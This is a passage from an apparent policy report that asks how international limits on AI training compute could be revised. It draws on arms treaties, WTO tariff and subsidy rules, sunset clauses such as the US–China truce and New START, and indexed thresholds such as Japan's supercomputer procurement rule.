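Compute changes much faster than these weapons did. The 35,000-ton limit on battleships lasted from 1922 to 1938, when members raised it by 29 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year, a rate at which it would grow by 29 per cent in about two months. It would grow by half during a three-month consultation like the one in the 1936 treaty, and 625-fold in the four years it took to negotiate the line between theatre and strategic missile defences.

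Governments also owned the battleships, tanks and interceptors that they limited, and could order their own forces to scrap them. Most large AI data centres belong to companies with lenders, customers and shareholders. Shipyards lost orders under the Washington Treaty, but no civilian customers needed the battleships. A lower compute limit could disrupt ordinary businesses, whose owners could then press legislators to reject it. Two of the three revisions in the 1990s stalled at ratification even without that kind of opposition.

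Training compute is also harder to count than ships or tanks. The 1936 treaty required members to report a ship's size and guns at least four months before they laid its keel, and a battleship then took years to build. A developer could finish a large training run in those four months. Inspectors who miscount tanks can count them again, but a finished run leaves no reliable physical trace of how much compute it used, so inspectors would depend on records from the developer or the data centre. They can count the chips, but the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so that count doesn't show how much compute went into training.

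Under an escalator clause for compute, governments would therefore face Hull's problem of suspecting that an outsider had passed the limit long before they could prove it. The 1936 treaty had no rule for what members could conclude from a refusal to answer, so Hull had to improvise. Negotiators could settle that in advance, for example by letting members treat an undeclared data centre above a certain size as if it were training at full capacity. This would give outsiders a reason to be open about small facilities, but it could also let members raise their limits based on a bad estimate.

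## What does trade renegotiation show about the choice of baseline?

Under most of the arms treaties, a government that wanted new terms had to persuade every other member or leave. Trade law also lets a government withdraw a commitment and compensate the partners who lose by it. Trade negotiators have also argued for decades about which baseline to use when measuring tariff cuts and farm subsidies.

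### Paying to raise a tariff

Each member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) keeps a list of the highest tariffs it may charge. Such a legal maximum is called a bound tariff. The rules for raising one come from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a 1947 treaty that the WTO took over. The WTO's *Article XXVIII*, a guide to the relevant article and its history, sets out the procedure:

1. The member gives notice, normally three to six months before the end of a three-year period. In special circumstances it can ask to negotiate at other times.
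2. It negotiates with the country to which it first made the promise and with its main supplier. It must also consult other substantial suppliers, in practice those with about 10 per cent of its market.
3. They look for compensation, such as lower tariffs on other products, that keeps trade about as free overall as before.
4. If they cannot agree, the member may raise the tariff anyway.
5. The affected suppliers then have six months to withdraw "substantially equivalent concessions" of their own.

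Suppose country A has promised to keep its tariff on bicycles at or below 5 per cent and wants to raise it to 15. Each year it imports $120 million of bicycles from B, $50 million from C and $30 million from several small suppliers. If trade stayed the same, the increase would add $12 million a year to the duty on B's bicycles and $5 million to the duty on C's. A could compensate B by cutting its tariff by 4 points on $300 million of shoes from B. If B refuses every offer, A may raise the tariff anyway, and B may add about $12 million to its own duties on A's goods. Negotiators also estimate how far trade will fall, so the extra duty is only a rough measure.

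The change therefore costs A about $17 million a year. A's government will go ahead if the higher tariff is worth $30 million to it, but not if the tariff is worth only $10 million. If B and C each had a veto, either could hold out for most of the $30 million. Loss aversion could also block the deal, because if B and C count losses double, they will want $24 million and $10 million in compensation, which together exceed A's gain. Under Article XXVIII, A can go ahead even if they refuse.

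The treaty's drafters worried about hold-outs. In 1947 one of them warned that a country could delay a change by claiming a very remote interest in the product, so they let the members decide by majority whose interest was large enough to count. Under an official note, neither compensation nor retaliation should exceed the value of the concession the member takes back.

That value depends on the baseline. The note uses trade at the time of the withdrawal, so if B sold A only $20 million of bicycles when A made its promise, breaking the promise now costs six times as much as it would have then.

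When a member replaces an unlimited tariff concession with a quota, a 1994 addition to the rules also requires compensation for expected growth in trade. Suppose imports over three years were 90, 100 and 110 units, and the member sets the quota at 110. Expected trade is the greater of the latest year's imports plus 10 per cent, or the three-year average plus recent growth (at least 10 per cent). Here it is 121 units, so the member owes compensation for the 11 units above the quota, even though that trade has not yet occurred.

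This formula would work badly for chips. If a buyer's purchases had grown from 10 to 20 to 40 units, the formula would put future trade at about 47, although it would reach 80 if the trend continued. If purchases were then frozen at 40, the buyer could claim compensation for only 7 of the 40 units it expected to lose.

Compensated withdrawal could still suit an agreement on access to chips or data centres, where each side can take back something of similar value. The US–China truce already works a little like this, though the two governments have no agreed measure of what is equivalent. It is harder to apply to a limit on training, because if one country raised its limit and the others raised theirs in response, all of them would face more dangerous models. Article XXVIII also only helps a government loosen its own obligations, so under a similar rule, a member that wanted a lower limit for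 everyone would still need the others' consent.

### Legal ceilings and actual tariffs

Many countries have applied tariffs (the rates they actually charge) much lower than their bound tariffs (the ceilings on those rates). According to Freund and Özden's *Trade Policy and Loss Aversion*, developing countries set their ceilings well above their applied tariffs so that they can raise tariffs when conditions worsen.

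In the Doha Round, which WTO members launched in 2001, negotiators measured cuts from the bound tariffs. Their 2008 draft for industrial goods used this formula:

new ceiling = (a × old ceiling) / (a + old ceiling)

The draft set the coefficient a at 8 for rich countries and at 20 to 25 for most developing ones. If a is 20, a tariff ceiling of 40 per cent falls to 13.3 per cent, a cut of two-thirds. But if the country charges only 10 per cent, importers pay the same as before. Applying the formula to the 10 per cent tariff instead would have cut it to 6.7 per cent.

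An exporter could fairly say that the country gave up nothing that day, and the country could reply that it gave up the right to charge 40 per cent. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance each year that the country will raise the tariff to the ceiling. The exporter's expected tariff is then 13 per cent under the old ceiling and 10.3 per cent under the new one, so the cut on paper lowers it by 2.7 points.

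There were also good reasons for not using applied tariffs. Countries that had already lowered their tariffs voluntarily would have had to cut them further, much as Poland wanted Denmark to cut emissions further because of its wind farms. Governments could also have raised their tariffs before the date of measurement. Where a product had no legal ceiling, the draft took the tariff charged in November 2001 and added 25 percentage points. A tariff of 10 per cent would count as 35 per cent, and the formula would reduce that to 12.7 per cent, which was still above the tariff charged, so importers would again pay the same.

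The choice of baseline alone did not cause the Doha Round to fail. Ministers' talks collapsed in July 2008, most visibly over when developing countries could raise farm tariffs above their existing ceilings to stop a surge of imports. Trade β Blog's *UPDATES* (2025), a running record of the farm talks, describes a draft from December 2008 as the closest the talks have come to a final agreement.

As in trade agreements, countries could lower the limit in a compute treaty without changing what they currently do, but the new limit would soon constrain them. Suppose a country may train models with up to 10²⁶ FLOP, its largest run has used 10²⁵, and it agrees to lower its limit to 2 × 10²⁵. Nothing changes at first, but if the country's largest runs grow fivefold a year, they will reach the new limit in about five months.

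### Prices from 1986–88

The WTO's Agreement on Agriculture limits subsidies that distort trade. Many developing countries buy grain from farmers at a price the government sets, known as the administered price, and the agreement counts this as a subsidy:

support = (administered price − reference price) × eligible quantity

The reference price is fixed at its 1986–88 average. For most developing countries, including India, support for a crop may not exceed 10 per cent of the crop's value.

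India's reference price for rice is $262.51 a tonne. Before world prices rose sharply in 2007–08, India paid farmers $205.92, so the formula showed no support. By 2012–13 India was paying $344.67. That was less than the average market price, but the formula showed a subsidy of about $82 a tonne, or 24 per cent of the price India paid.

Inflation alone can push a country over the limit. In the table, the administered price starts equal to the reference price and rises 5 per cent a year with inflation, so farmers never get more in real terms. The last two columns show measured support as a share of the crop's value at the administered price.

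| Years | Administered price | Support if the whole crop counts | Support if 40% of the crop counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 110 | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 116 | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| 6 | 134 | 25.4% | 10.2% |
| 20 | 265 | 62.3% | 24.9% |

If the whole crop counts, the government breaks the limit in the third year. To stay within it, the government could never pay more than 111, which after twenty years would buy only what 42 bought at the start.

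The table also shows why governments argue about which part of the crop is eligible. They disagree about which currency to use, too. India reports its support in dollars, which hides some of the inflation because the rupee has lost value against the dollar. In 2018 the United States recalculated India's figures in rupees, counted the whole crop as eligible, and put support for rice at more than 70 per cent of the crop's value.

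Calvo's *World Trade Organization Agriculture Negotiations at the 14th Ministerial Conference* explains that many developing countries want to change the reference price because it ignores inflation. Other members worry that subsidised grain will end up on world markets. A fixed price is also predictable. If the formula used current world prices, a fall in those prices could put India over the limit even if its policy hadn't changed.

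In 2013 members agreed on a "peace clause", meant to be temporary, that protects existing stockholding programmes from legal challenge if governments meet certain conditions. The next year India refused to approve an agreement on customs procedures until it had a firmer guarantee. That November, members agreed that the clause would last until they found a permanent solution. Business Standard's *When India said 'no' at WTO* (2026) credits India's refusal with helping to preserve the protection. India used the clause in 2020, when it reported rice support of about 11 per cent.

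India had in effect changed its reversion point. If talks fail, the old formula remains, but nobody can use it to challenge the protected programmes. India therefore loses much less by waiting, which may help explain why the formula has survived.

As of late November 2026, members had not updated it. Their ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March was the third in a row to end with no outcome on agriculture, according to Trade β Blog. More than four years ago, about eighty developing countries, from groups that include India, proposed a new method of calculating support. The WTO's *Members briefed on food export restrictions history, safeguard mechanism* (2026) reports that on 23 November several members again asked for talks based on that proposal, while at least one refused to settle the issue outside a broader deal. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

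Inflation tightens the subsidy limit, so the countries bound by that limit ask for a change, and those that benefit from the delay can refuse. A compute limit loosens as algorithms improve, so the members that wanted more restraint would ask for a change.

### A list of technology products

The Information Technology Agreement is the closest trade case to compute governance because of the products it covers, which include semiconductors and chip-making equipment according to the US Trade Representative's page *Information Technology*. It began in 1996 with 29 participants, who promised to remove all tariffs on the covered products. The WTO's *Information Technology Agreement* gives a later total of 82 participants, which account for about 97 per cent of world trade in these products.

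The list soon went out of date. By 2012 it left out many new products, including chips that combine several components in one package. Some of these products faced high tariffs in certain markets, such as 14 per cent on game consoles and 35 per cent on video cameras. The agreement called for periodic reviews, but members had added nothing to the list in the 18 years since the agreement took effect, as Snead (2015) pointed out.

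Negotiations on a longer list began in 2012, and a deal between the United States and China in November 2014 made it possible to finish them. In 2015 the participants agreed to add 201 products, with trade worth about $1.3 trillion a year. The WTO's *The Expansion of Trade in Information Technology Products* (2015) estimated that they would remove tariffs on 88 per cent of their imports of these products by July 2016 and on 95.4 per cent by 2019. Participants had five years to remove tariffs on sensitive products, or seven in exceptional cases.

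The 53 WTO members that joined could go ahead without everyone in the original agreement. Because they removed the tariffs for imports from every WTO member, countries that stayed out benefited too. This gave the participants a reason to wait until most major traders had joined. Together, the 53 members accounted for about 90 per cent of trade in the new products.

A group of willing countries could update a list of controlled chips in a similar way. Outsiders would be a bigger problem for a limit on training, because a single country training models above the limit could defeat its purpose, while a country that keeps its tariff on video cameras does little harm to the others' agreement. Even the tariff update, from which most participants expected to gain, took 18 years.

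### Is loss aversion visible in trade policy?

Governments often protect shrinking industries and keep the protection for years. Loss aversion could explain both. For an earlier draft of their 2008 paper, Freund and Özden surveyed 303 visitors to the National Mall in Washington. Each person read one of three descriptions of a tariff that kept the price of a common product at $40 instead of $30.

| What the tariff would do | Share in favour |
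|---|---|
| New tariff, to prevent a $20 million loss and a 10% pay cut | 60% |
| New tariff, to raise profits by $20 million and pay by 10% | 37% |
| Existing tariff, whose removal would cut profits by $20 million and pay by 10% | 61% |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison. In both, people chose between the same two prices and the same difference in profits and pay, and only the starting point differed. Most people opposed introducing the tariff but wanted to keep it once it existed. Some may have reasoned that workers had already made plans around their pay and would struggle to adjust, which would be a sensible concern.

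Freund and Özden then added loss aversion to a standard model of trade policy. Suppose an industry is used to a price of 100 and the world price falls to 90. The government adds a tariff of 10 to bring the domestic price back to 100. If the world price keeps falling, the government raises the tariff to match until protection costs consumers too much, then starts to reduce it. By then 100 has become the reference point, so removing the tariff feels like a loss.

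They compare this with the American steel industry, where policy kept average prices above $350 a tonne until March 1999, while world prices moved between $230 and $450. Older steelmakers asked for protection when prices fell, but newer, growing firms refused to join them. The pattern fits the model, though the draft does not statistically test the model against other explanations.

Tovar (2009), in *The effects of loss aversion on trade policy*, built a model in which governments and lobbies respond to people's gains and losses, then used a nonlinear regression to estimate λ, the weight on losses relative to gains, from the protection that industries received. The estimates were about 2, close to the figure from laboratory studies.

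The leading lobbying model, which Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman published in 1994, predicts the opposite of these facts. In that model a higher price is worth more to an industry that sells more, so a shrinking industry should offer politicians less and get less protection. This weakens the objection that lobbying explains the facts because firms that are losing money have a strong reason to ask for help. *The Effects of Loss Aversion on Trade Policy*, the dissertation version of Tovar's study, also found that the data favoured the loss-aversion model over Grossman and Helpman's.

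Tovar's comparison with one lobbying model does not rule out other explanations based on lobbying. If protection made a growing industry more profitable, new firms could enter and compete the extra profit away. Few new firms want to enter a declining industry, so its existing firms keep the extra profit and have more reason to lobby, even if nobody is loss averse.

Lobbying and loss aversion may also work together. Tovar found signs of loss aversion in the pattern of which industries organised to lobby. The survey also suggests a role for loss aversion, because the starting point strongly affected respondents even though most of them were not lobbying for anyone. Loss aversion therefore probably helps tariffs persist, but these studies cannot show how much.

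If a few companies oppose revising a chip control to protect their profits, presenting the revision as part of a new agreement will do little, and the government may have to compensate or outvote them.

### When governments reopen investment treaties

Governments may also leave an agreement alone because they haven't noticed what is wrong with it. Haftel and Thompson tested this idea in *When do states renegotiate investment agreements?* (2018), which studies treaties in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. Many of these treaties let a foreign investor take a government to arbitration. The wording is often vague, so a government may learn what it has promised only when an investor brings a claim.

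Haftel and Thompson followed 2,043 treaties year by year until 2010 and found 177 renegotiations. They used survival analysis, which estimates how different factors change the chance that a treaty will be renegotiated in a given year, and checked the results with two other statistical methods. The model predicted that about 15 per cent of treaties would be renegotiated within thirty years if neither government had faced a recent claim, and about 25 per cent if the two governments had faced at least three claims in the previous three years.

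Claims against other countries made no such difference. Treaties were more likely to change as they got older, after a government of a different ideology took office, or when a member joined the EU. Changes in the two countries' relative wealth had no detectable effect, which is a little surprising because people often explain treaty revisions by shifts in power.

The study cannot prove that claims cause renegotiation, because governments with badly written treaties may attract more claims and also have more to fix. But the study controls for the most obvious alternative explanations, and several governments have said that arbitration led them to rethink their treaties.

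If compute agreements follow the same pattern, a government may pay more attention to a minor incident at home than to a serious one abroad. The comparison is limited because governments learn what a treaty means through arbitration, whereas anyone can see from published estimates that a compute threshold is becoming outdated.

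## Do expiry dates and scheduled reviews make revision easier?

Haftel and Thompson found in *When do states renegotiate investment agreements?* that governments may ignore an ageing treaty until a dispute exposes its flaws. A sunset clause, which ends a rule or agreement on a set date unless the parties renew it, makes them revisit the terms even if nothing has gone wrong. If they cannot agree, the rule or agreement ends instead of continuing unchanged.

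### What an expiry date changes

A party that likes a permanent agreement can keep it by refusing every proposal to change it. If the agreement is about to expire, the reversion point is no agreement, so that party has to bargain to keep what it has.

An expiry date can make a revision possible, and it gives more bargaining power to whichever side would lose less if the agreement lapsed. Suppose a compute agreement is worth 6 a year to country A and 2 to country B, and a proposed revision would be worth 4 to A and 5 to B. If the agreement is permanent, A refuses the revision. If it is about to expire, B can refuse to renew the old terms and offer only the new ones, and A would rather have 4 than nothing. A can try the same tactic by offering only the old terms, since B would rather have 2 than nothing. But B's threat is easier to believe, because B would lose 2 a year if the agreement lapsed,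 while A would lose 6.

Expiry and review clauses differ in how much pressure they put on the parties to renegotiate. Some agreements expire automatically, and the parties need a new one to continue. Others expire but can be extended through a simple procedure. A third type only requires the parties to hold a review, and the old terms continue whatever the review concludes. The Information Technology Agreement called for periodic reviews of this kind, and its members added no products for 18 years.

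### The US–China truce

The US–China truce consists of suspensions that each government can renew separately. The American suspension of the affiliates rule was due to end after a year, on 9 November 2026, and the Bureau of Industry and Security extended it only to 10 January 2027. ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the extension of the truce on 23 September. But China published its matching measures only a day before the truce would have expired, according to The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026).

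| Suspended measure | Government | Suspension now ends |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates rule | United States | 10 January 2027 |
| Measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding | United States | 9 January |
| Additional 24% tariff on American goods | China | 10 January |
| Port fees on ships linked to the United States | China | 10 January |
| Additional export controls on rare earths | China | 10 January |
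| Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony | China | 27 January |

Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that, according to the commerce ministry, the suspension for the metals ends on 27 January, 17 days after most of the others. The Straits Times, however, wrote that the last extension brought the metals into line with the rest of the truce.

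The same gap was useful to China in November. The United States tightened its rules on remote access to chips on 16 November, a week after China had renewed most of its suspensions but before the one on metals expired. China could have retaliated on the metals without reversing the renewals it had just announced. It extended the metals suspension too, but if the rest of the truce lapses in January, it will again have 17 days to decide about the metals.

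The renewals have brought some new trade terms. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reported in September that the two governments had agreed to discuss reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and to set up a working group on agriculture. Law360's *US, China Agree To Trade Truce Extension, Greer Says* describes an agreement on preferential tariffs for some goods while talks on a broader deal continue. Bessent said he had explored "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", but did not promise one by January.

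On export controls, the renewals have so far produced only delay. The Bureau of Industry and Security neither amended the affiliates rule nor withdrew it. When it extended the suspension, it deferred public comments on the rule to a later rulemaking. More than a year after publication, the bureau had still not decided whether the rule's terms were right.

Both governments also renewed some terms after the circumstances behind them had changed. China had suspended its 24 per cent tariff in return for the United States suspending an equal one. As Ma reports, China's tariff commission noted in November that the emergency-powers tariffs had since been ruled invalid and that Washington planned to replace them under a different law. The commission still extended China's suspension and said it would adjust to whatever the United States did next.

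Each side kept most of its leverage. The Straits Times observed that Beijing could have retaliated without announcing any new restriction, simply by letting the metals suspension expire. Washington could do the same with the affiliates rule, or with the 178 tariff exemptions for Chinese goods that it also extended to 10 January. The United States could also threaten new tariffs through its trade investigation into Chinese overcapacity, which officials expected to finish by the end of the year.

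A full year's renewal would have ruled out these threats for longer. The two-month renewal meant they could be used again sooner, but it gave companies only what China Briefing's *Xi-Trump Meeting in Washington* (2026) called "important but short-lived clarity". A company can place an urgent order within two months, but it can hardly plan a data centre around permission that may end so soon. In early December the January deadline still stood, and the two presidents were due to meet again that month at a Group of 20 summit in Florida.

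### Three deadlines that passed in 2026

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) took effect in 2020 with a 16-year term. Its drafters tried to avoid a last-minute crisis by making the three governments decide after six years whether to extend it to 2042. The United States declined on 1 July 2026. According to CBS News' *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico*, unless the three governments agree to an extension, the agreement will be reviewed every year and will expire in 2036.

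Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the United States would not renew the USMCA "in its current form" and would keep talking to its partners about the agreement's shortcomings (WTAQ, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review*, 2026). This let Washington ask for changes without losing any of the agreement's present benefits, but its partners had not lost anything either. Mexico's president said "today is not a deadline", and the country's economy minister said that Mexico was in no rush (Lawder, *US declines to extend North American trade deal*, 2026).

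Four months later the agreement was still unrenewed, and the United States was charging 50 per cent tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian goods, according to Mendoza (2026), in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*. Canada would feel those tariffs immediately, whereas the expiry date was almost ten years away. If the tariffs lead to a revision, the review clause will be only part of the reason.

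New START had a harder deadline. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. It ran for ten years from February 2011 and allowed a single extension of up to five years. The first Trump administration wanted a broader deal that would cover more kinds of warhead. The Biden administration took office with about two weeks left. Two days before the deadline, the United States and Russia extended the treaty for the full five years without changing the limits.

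The extension gave them five years to negotiate a successor. Russia invaded Ukraine a year later, and in 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, though it promised to respect the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for a year after expiry if the United States did too. The two governments had not made a binding agreement to do so when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

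A permanent treaty might not have survived either, since the United States left the permanent treaty on missile defences and Russia left the one on conventional forces in Europe. But a government had to give notice and take the blame to leave those treaties. New START ended without either government acting, at a time when they were barely cooperating on arms control. It allowed only one extension, which had already been used, so even two willing governments would have needed a new legal arrangement to keep the limits binding.

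The World Trade Organization's moratorium on digital duties shows how renewal can become routine and then fail. In 1998 members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded films and software. They kept renewing it, usually at their ministerial conferences, without settling exactly what counted as a transmission. India, South Africa and others complained that the moratorium cost developing countries revenue. In 2024 members agreed that it would end at their next conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

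The WTO conference closed on 30 March (Trade β Blog, *The WTO conference was worse than we expected*, 2026). Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the moratorium had lapsed by October and that members meeting that month took no decision on it. Because members normally act by consensus, any one of them could block the renewal of this temporary moratorium, or could have blocked the repeal of a permanent one.

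Some WTO members had already negotiated a separate agreement on electronic commerce, whose 2024 text bans the same duties between its parties. It now has 67 members, but its legal status is in dispute. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that Singapore and China defended interim arrangements for the agreement in July. The blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that in October the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for accepting the agreement for deposit, and the European Union defended her right to do so. Governments that want to keep a lapsed compute limit among themselves could avoid such a dispute by writing that option into the original text.

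### Why do so many treaties have fixed terms?

Despite these risks, governments choose fixed terms more often than permanent ones. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, dating from 1925 to 2004 and covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) reports that more than half have a fixed term. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that the share is just over half for environmental agreements and above 80 per cent for economic ones.

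Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, attributes the pattern to uncertainty. About 60 per cent of the agreements involved a high risk that later events would change who gained from them, or serious doubt about how they would work in practice. Koremenos found that governments used fixed terms more when this uncertainty was greater and when they were more averse to risk, and less when fixed terms were burdensome. Different researchers judged the problems behind each agreement and recorded its clauses, so those judging the problems could not infer uncertainty from an expiry date.

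The way Koremenos counts agreements probably raises the share with fixed terms. According to a working paper on the project, also called *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2009), an extended agreement counts once but a renegotiated one counts as a new agreement. A series of short agreements can therefore appear several times in the list from which the sample was drawn, while a permanent treaty appears only once. The sample also excludes informal arrangements, so it would leave out a bargain like the US–China truce.

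*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001) uses a mathematical model to explain why short terms can help. The parties do not know at first how an agreement will divide the benefits, but they learn from experience and can then renegotiate. The less they know at the start, the more they gain from limiting the agreement's duration. "Noise" weakens the case for renegotiation because it makes experience harder to interpret. For example, if a country's AI companies fall behind during the first two years of a compute limit, and investment also collapses in those years, negotiators will struggle to tell how much of the harm came from the limit.

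Coffee is Koremenos' best example of this learning. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas to raise and stabilise prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected their own output to grow. Koremenos argues that the two sides could not have settled this dispute in a permanent agreement. A limited term let each side accept the first quotas and reopen them later. Members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 per cent in the 1983 one.

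This resembles a dispute over shares of AI chips between countries that lead today and countries that expect to catch up. Unlike the renewals of the US–China truce, the coffee negotiations changed the quotas, and they were several years apart, so members had time to see how production had shifted. The quotas did not last, but Koremenos treats the end of the system as a success because prices had stabilised, Latin American economies had diversified and the Cold War was over. Many exporters would have disagreed, since prices fell sharply when members failed to agree on new quotas in 1989.

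Fixed terms also seem to speed up the first negotiation. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) tested Fearon's idea that governments bargain harder over terms they expect to last. In a random sample, agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as those with a fixed term or an otherwise short expected life. Governments may tend to choose permanent terms for harder problems, which could explain part of the difference. A full renegotiation can also use up the time saved, for example if a permanent agreement takes two years to negotiate and a fixed-term one takes a year each time.

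### What short terms cost

Governments invest less in an agreement if they think it will soon end. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* makes this argument about clauses that allow easy withdrawal. These clauses attract members, but a government that fears its partners will leave has less reason to spend money on complying.

The argument also applies to expiry dates, though the chance of renewal can matter more than the length of the term. Suppose a system for monitoring data centres costs 10 to build and is worth 4 for each year the agreement lasts. Under a three-year term with no renewal, the system is worth 12, so governments build it. Under a one-year term with a 50 per cent chance of renewal each year, it is worth only 8 on average, so they do not. If the chance of renewal is 75 per cent, the system is worth 16 on average, more than under the three-year term.

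Koremenos would reply that a short commitment can be more reliable while it lasts, because members that expect to renegotiate soon have less reason to break it. The coffee agreement required much more of its members than many permanent treaties do. A fixed expiry date also lets governments plan, whereas a partner can withdraw from a permanent treaty at a few months' notice. But a country that builds monitoring equipment needs some confidence about what happens after the agreement expires.

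Choosing a term is harder for compute agreements. Algorithms improve so quickly that a term of about a year would suit a compute limit, but governments could not renegotiate a whole treaty every year.

They could instead make the reporting and inspection rules permanent and let only the number expire. Governments would then have a reason to invest in monitoring, and if they failed to agree on the number, they would still have the information they need for the next attempt. They could also borrow the USMCA's early decision date, on a much shorter scale, by requiring members to declare six months before expiry whether they would renew the number. That would give them time to negotiate before it lapsed.

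The rule that applies after a limit expires matters more than the expiry date. In a treaty that limits training, the member that wants more restraint usually has the most to lose from a lapse. If no limit applies after expiry, the laxer members can demand a higher one before they agree to renew. If a lower limit applies, the laxer members have to negotiate to avoid it. They may refuse to sign such a treaty, or leave when the lower limit takes effect, so that limit has to be strict enough to make them negotiate but mild enough that they sign and stay in the treaty.

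## Can a threshold be written to adjust itself?

An expiry date makes governments negotiate again, but they may still fail to agree on a new number. An indexed threshold can change without a new agreement because it follows a formula or a measured quantity. It can rise or fall at a fixed rate, or it can be tied to the largest models or best chips in the world, or to what a rival can make.

### A threshold that rose by a fifth a year

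Japan and the United States have used a fixed rate for supercomputers. Since 1987 Japan has had special rules for how its public bodies buy these machines, because American manufacturers had found it hard to sell to those bodies. These rules are separate from the export controls that the two countries coordinated. The Government of Japan's *Procedures to Introduce Supercomputers* requires buyers to give suppliers at least 40 days to respond to their plans, 50 days to comment on the specifications and 40 days to bid. Suppliers can complain to a review board. The rules apply only to computers above a certain theoretical speed, and a separate set from 1992 covers slower ones.

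The *Japan Supercomputer Procurement Agreement (1990)* set this threshold at 300 million FLOP per second and offered yearly reviews. Japan announced later increases in letters to American trade officials. The Japanese ambassador in Washington doubled the threshold (Yanai, 2000), and the embassy's minister for economic affairs raised it 33-fold after nine years without a change (Yamanouchi, 2014).

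| In force from | Threshold (trillion FLOP per second) | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| May 1990 | 0.0003 | – |
| April 2000 | 0.1 | 1.8-fold |
| 2005 | 1.5 | 1.7-fold |
| April 2014 | 50 | 1.5-fold |
| December 2019 | 2,000 | 1.9-fold |
| December 2020 | 2,400 | 1.2-fold |
| December 2021 | 2,880 | 1.2-fold |

The last three rows come from a single exchange of letters, in which the Government of Japan (2019) announced two future increases along with the immediate one. They follow the simplest kind of index:

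T(t) = T₀ × gᵗ

Here T₀ is the starting threshold, g is the yearly growth factor and t is the number of years. The letters set T₀ at 2,000 trillion FLOP per second and g at 1.2. After the second automatic increase, the threshold would stay fixed until the governments exchanged letters again. They planned a review in 2022 to decide whether to keep the factor of 1.2 or choose another based on international supercomputer rankings.

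Most of the threshold's rise came from negotiators, who raised it 40-fold in one step. The formula's two automatic increases then added 44 per cent.

It is unclear whether the threshold has moved since. Kobe University's *政府調達に関する協定適用対象契約及び基準額等一覧表（令和８、９年度）* (2026), a table of procurement limits for the 2026 and 2027 fiscal years, still gives 2,880 trillion. But the Government Procurement Review Board's *報告書* (2024), a ruling on a complaint against Tohoku University, applied the rules because the university was buying a computer of 4,000 trillion FLOP per second or more. That figure may have been only the university's specification, or it may have been a new threshold, since Japan amended the guidelines containing these rules in March 2023, according to the Cabinet Office's *政府調達手続に関する運用指針等について* (2014).

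Neither figure is evidence that the formula kept running. Four more increases by a factor of 1.2 would have brought the threshold to about 5,970 trillion by December 2025, and the formula would not have produced 4,000.

Kobe University's table also contains an index that is still in use. International procurement rules apply to purchases of goods above 100,000 special drawing rights, a unit that the International Monetary Fund values from a basket of currencies. Japan's finance minister resets the yen equivalent every two years. It was ¥15 million for 2022 and 2023, according to Kobe University's *政府調達に関する協定適用対象契約及び基準額等一覧表（令和４、５年度）*, and is now ¥20 million. Nobody has to negotiate this change, because exchange rates are public and neither government would manipulate its currency to win a computer contract.

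### Was 1.2 the right factor?

The right growth rate for the threshold depends on which computers the governments wanted it to track. On the TOP500, the main international ranking of supercomputers, the speed of the first-place machine grew nearly twelvefold between November 2019 and November 2024, or about 1.6-fold a year. The speed of the 500th-place machine only doubled, which is about 1.15-fold a year. The threshold was much closer to the bottom of the ranking than to the top, so 1.2-fold a year was a sensible guess.

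A factor based on past growth would have raised the threshold too quickly after 2019. The threshold had risen by an average of 1.7-fold a year between 1990 and 2019. At that rate it would have risen another 14-fold by late 2024, exempting many computers that the rules were meant to cover. But the factor of 1.2 would have been too low before 2019. If it had applied from April 2014, the threshold would have reached only about 142 trillion FLOP per second by the time the governments chose 2,000 trillion.

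A threshold that changes at a fixed rate has no inputs to manipulate, requires no secret data, and lets companies know years ahead which limit will apply. But if the rate is wrong, the error compounds. If a treaty's training limit fell threefold a year while the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold, the limit would be about 37 times too high after three years.

A known schedule can also make developers rush. If a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP is due to fall to 3.3 × 10²⁴ on 1 January, a developer planning a run of 8 × 10²⁴ will try to finish it before then. Smaller, more frequent steps would weaken this incentive.

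Japan and the United States had an easy case. In 2014 and 2019 the American official who answered Japan's letters agreed that the threshold needed to rise, and leaving it too low mainly meant that universities followed a slow procedure for ordinary machines. Members of a training treaty would often disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold, and setting it too high could let someone train a dangerous model.

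### Following the largest training run

A threshold can instead follow a measured frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* models a rule under which a regulator notes the largest model at the start of each three-month period. Any model trained in that period with at least a tenth as much compute has to meet extra reporting or transparency requirements. In general:

T(t) = F(t) / k

F(t) is the compute used for the largest training run so far, and k sets how far below F(t) a model can be in training compute and still count. The paper tests k at about 3.2, 10 and 32, or 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude.

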